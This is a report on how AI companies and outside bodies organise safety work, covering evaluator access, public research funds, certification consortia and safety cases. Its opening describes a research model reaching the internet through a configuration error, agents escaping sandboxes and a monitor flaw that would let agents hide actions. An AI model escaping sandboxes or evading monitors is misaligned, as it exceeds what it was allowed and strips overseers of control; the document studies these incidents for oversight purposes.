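OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and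 mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before resuming training.

These pauses show that safety concerns can stop expensive work, which the Superalignment team's history might have led people to doubt. But they came after agents had broken out of their test systems, and in OpenAI's case after the intrusion had become public. By then, the company faced possible lawsuits, an investigation in the US Senate and further damage to its own systems. The Superalignment team, by contrast, worked on dangers from future systems, so neglecting it caused the company no immediate harm.

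GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a safety finding can stop a product before it does any damage. In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because, in internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. If the report is right, OpenAI found a fault before customers did and gave up a major launch because of it. Outsiders have no access to the tests, so they cannot tell how serious the fault was or whether a weaker finding would also have stopped the release.

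Most of what is known about the pauses comes from the companies, but METR and Redwood Research have examined some of OpenAI's safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October the two organisations described several new weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The next day, OpenAI disclosed that training had resumed. It said its own tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, so a more difficult one may exist. It also told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

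## Arrangements that combine the two models

In June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two partners. The company has no product that would take chips away from its researchers. Research-first companies like SSI try to combine industry's money with the protection of a foundational institute. Other arrangements can provide some of the benefits of both models. Governments can pay for theory that companies are free to use, manufacturers and universities can look together for methods that regulators will accept, and AI companies can let outside evaluators work on their premises.

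### Research-first companies

Investors fund a research-first company, so it has no customers to satisfy. SSI says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) puts SSI's total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia.

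Singh also reports that The Economist counted 29 such laboratories founded over two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion. Less than 35% had released anything commercial. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

The last figure is a bad sign for safety, because other researchers can't build on work they haven't seen. A company without customers still has competitors, so it has reason to keep a good idea to itself. Some of these companies do publish, including Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* describes Sakana's "AI scientist", which wrote a paper that passed the first round of review for a leading AI conference. Sakana reported this in *Nature* in March 2026. That round was not very hard to pass, since more than two-thirds of the human-written papers also passed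 it.

Investors may wait years for a return, but they eventually expect one. SSI reached a reported valuation of $32 billion, so an investor who bought in at that price and wants ten times the money back needs the company to be worth at least $320 billion. That is hard to imagine unless it sells something. An $8 billion endowment could pay out 5%, or $400 million, a year more or less indefinitely without owing anyone a return. Nvidia also profits when laboratories buy more chips, which gives it a reason to prefer research that needs a lot of them.

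Earlier research-first organisations did not stay research-first. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, created a for-profit arm to attract investors in 2019 and was selling access to GPT-3 a year later. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, then spent years asking for more legal independence, which Google refused in 2021. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and already offers a platform for customising models. Patient investors postpone commercial pressure on a lab but don't make it independent, because they can later demand returns.

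Because SSI has no users, it also lacks evidence about how its systems fail in use. Sutskever seems to have begun to see this as a problem, since he said in a November 2025 interview that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance.

### Public money for theory

The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. By then the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen about 60 projects. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and some teams also get computing time.

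The grants let researchers give away results that no single company has much reason to pay for, and so address the problem that Nelson and Arrow described.

Research on "debate" is an example of theory that a company could use. Geoffrey Irving, now the institute's chief scientist, proposed the method with two colleagues at OpenAI in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge who could not assess either answer without help. Researchers hope that lies will be easier to expose than to defend.

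A dishonest system can get around this with a very long argument. If the argument has a million steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. The honest system may not be able to find it either. In 2025, Irving and two researchers at Google DeepMind, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, proposed a version in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The second system doesn't have to find the wrong step, as long as it isn't too confident that the smaller claims are all true. They proved that under certain conditions an honest system can win without needing vastly more computing power than its opponent. One condition is that tiny changes in those estimates must not change the final answer.

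The proof describes idealised players, and trained models may not play as well. Even if they do, no company has to adopt the method. The fund is also small, at £27 million, which is roughly what LawZero has raised. Divided evenly among 60 projects, the money comes to £450,000 each, enough for a small team for a year or two. Companies that contribute might steer the fund towards problems that suit them, though a company that wanted to control the research could do it in-house. Most of the projects started too recently for anyone to judge their results.

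### Consortia for certifiable AI

An aircraft manufacturer can't sell a plane until an aviation authority approves it, so a proof of safety acceptable to the authority is worth money. The Toulouse institute ANITI, which the French government set up in 2019, brings together universities and companies such as Airbus. DEEL, a closely connected project on dependable and explainable machine learning, puts French and Canadian academics in joint teams with engineers from companies that make aircraft, cars and trains. The companies share the cost of developing methods that none of them could easily keep to itself. They also have reason to agree on those methods, because an authority is more likely to accept a technique that a whole industry understands.

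In 2021 a DEEL working group published *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, which sets out seven obstacles to approval. Two of them are specifying what a learned program should do and showing that its training data cover the conditions of use. Writing the list required both group members who knew the certification rules and members who knew the mathematics.

DEEL has also released free software, including a library for building image classifiers whose scores can never change by more than the picture does. If the leading label is ahead by 0.6, changing the picture by less than 0.3 cannot change the label, because the leading score falls by less than 0.3 and every other score rises by less than 0.3. Unlike randomised smoothing, this guarantee needs only one run of the network, but classifiers built this way are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures.

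Another library uses conformal prediction, which works with a network of any size. For example, a camera system might estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway. Engineers run it on 99 landings where they know the true distance, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the next landing is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th error on the list. If that error was 12 metres, the system can report its estimate plus or minus 12 metres, and that range will contain the true distance nine times out of ten.

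The guarantee can fail if the next landing is in fog and the 99 were not. Its 90% level is also far below what aviation requires. Engineers would need data from about a billion landings to state a range that the error would exceed only once in a billion landings. The mathematics is sound, but the method is limited by the same shortage of evidence as ordinary testing.

These methods suit tasks with a clear physical measure of success, and they probably won't transfer easily to a chatbot. The consortium model may not transfer either. Airbus takes part because it needs a regulator's approval to sell its products, whereas developers of general-purpose AI have mostly been able to release theirs without such approval.

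### Evaluators on the premises

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access to its staff and systems. The arrangement is meant to weaken the company's incentive to conceal bad news. Ignoring a warning is riskier if the evaluator can see the same evidence and publish it.

Outside evaluators have usually had much less freedom. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that these evaluators often get limited time, information and access to the model. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary.

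OpenAI tried a closer arrangement that summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test its monitoring of agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details, and the researchers had no right to disclose what it removed.

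In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October, in negotiations over the details, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

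Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that they can tell readers whether they think a removal was justified. METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

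OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms in the table come mostly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can talk to freely |
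| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Employees can see much more than this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support them on this point.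 OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo did obtain some useful rights. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals weaken its conclusions. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These rights let Apollo give readers some warning that evidence is missing, which the summer's researchers could not do.

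The companies also choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the inspectors. Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing other significant business ties of this kind. METR is better protected because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

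It is too early to say what evaluators will learn from employee-level access. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had done similar reviews before it had this access. Better access also won't fix weak methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test.

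### Safety cases

An evaluator with good access still needs to know which facts would justify releasing a model. A safety case sets them out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for decades. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

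A safety case has claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. The evidence can be of any kind, so a proof and a set of test results can support the same conclusion.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to prepare medicines. A language model reads the doctor's note and selects the drug and the dose. A small program, the limiter, then blocks any dose above the patient's safe limit. A simple safety case might look like this:

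- **Claim:** the system will not give the next patient the wrong drug or an excessive dose.
- **Argument:** this can happen only if the language model selects the wrong drug or the limiter lets an excessive dose through.
- **Evidence about the language model:** it selected the right drug in 10,000 trials out of 10,000. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most about 0.03%.
- **Evidence about the limiter:** engineers have proved that it never lets an excessive dose through, provided that their model of the pump and the patient records is right. They judge that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong.

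The limiter contributes no failures if the model is right, and the engineers cautiously assume that the patient will come to harm if it is wrong. The total risk is at most 1% + 0.03% = 1.03%, and nearly all of it comes from an assumption. Another 10,000 clean trials would lower the total only to 1.015%, while halving the doubt about the pump and the records would lower it to 0.53%, so the hospital should send its engineers to check the pump.

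The two figures can be added even if the failures aren't independent, because the chance that at least one happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But the argument must cover every way of failing, and this one leaves out the case where the correct medicine goes to the wrong patient. The trials must also use notes like the ones doctors will write.

The 0.03% is a statistical bound at 95% confidence, while the 1% is the engineers' opinion. If they should have said 5%, the total would be about 5%, and no amount of testing on the language model would reveal the mistake. But a wrong model need not always cause harm. If it harmed only one patient in a thousand, its contribution would fall from 1% to 0.001%, and the language model would become the main concern.

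The balance also changes with the number of patients. Over 1,000 patients, a failure rate of 0.03% gives a 26% chance of at least one wrong drug. The 1% stays the same, because the engineers' model is either right for all the patients or wrong for all of them. After about 34 patients, the language model adds more risk than the limiter does. A safety case therefore has to state how much use it covers.

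For general-purpose AI, the argument is harder to build. Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one in 2025 for an AI system that does research inside a company and has been trained through debate to be honest. It rests on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will stay that honest in use, and the work can tolerate occasional errors. Tests can support the first claim and monitoring the third. The second needs theory, such as the result Irving and his colleagues proved about idealised debaters. With the claims set out this way, theorists can see which missing result would matter to a company, and the company can see which of its tests depend on theory that hasn't been established.

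In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before they begin a frontier training run. Requiring the case that early makes sense, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any decision about release. But a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, so the case would have to rest on earlier models, the strength of the sandboxes, and how quickly staff would notice and stop a problem. After this summer's escapes, that evidence is easier to collect than evidence about how a future model will behave, though it would need frequent updating as models improve.

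One objection is that developers would write their own safety cases, knowing from the start which conclusion they needed. This has gone badly wrong in aviation. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although BAE Systems had produced a safety case for the fleet. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the work had become a paperwork exercise because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. They had left many hazards unresolved, and an independent adviser had approved the safety case without examining it properly.

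There is similar evidence from AI. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up its own development and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

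Developers probably still have to write the first draft of a safety case, because nobody else knows their systems well enough. Oil companies write their own safety cases too, but a British regulator has to accept the case before a platform can operate. OpenAI's agreements are a small step towards outside review. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo can publish a finding that any of these claims is false, but under its agreement it cannot stop a training run.
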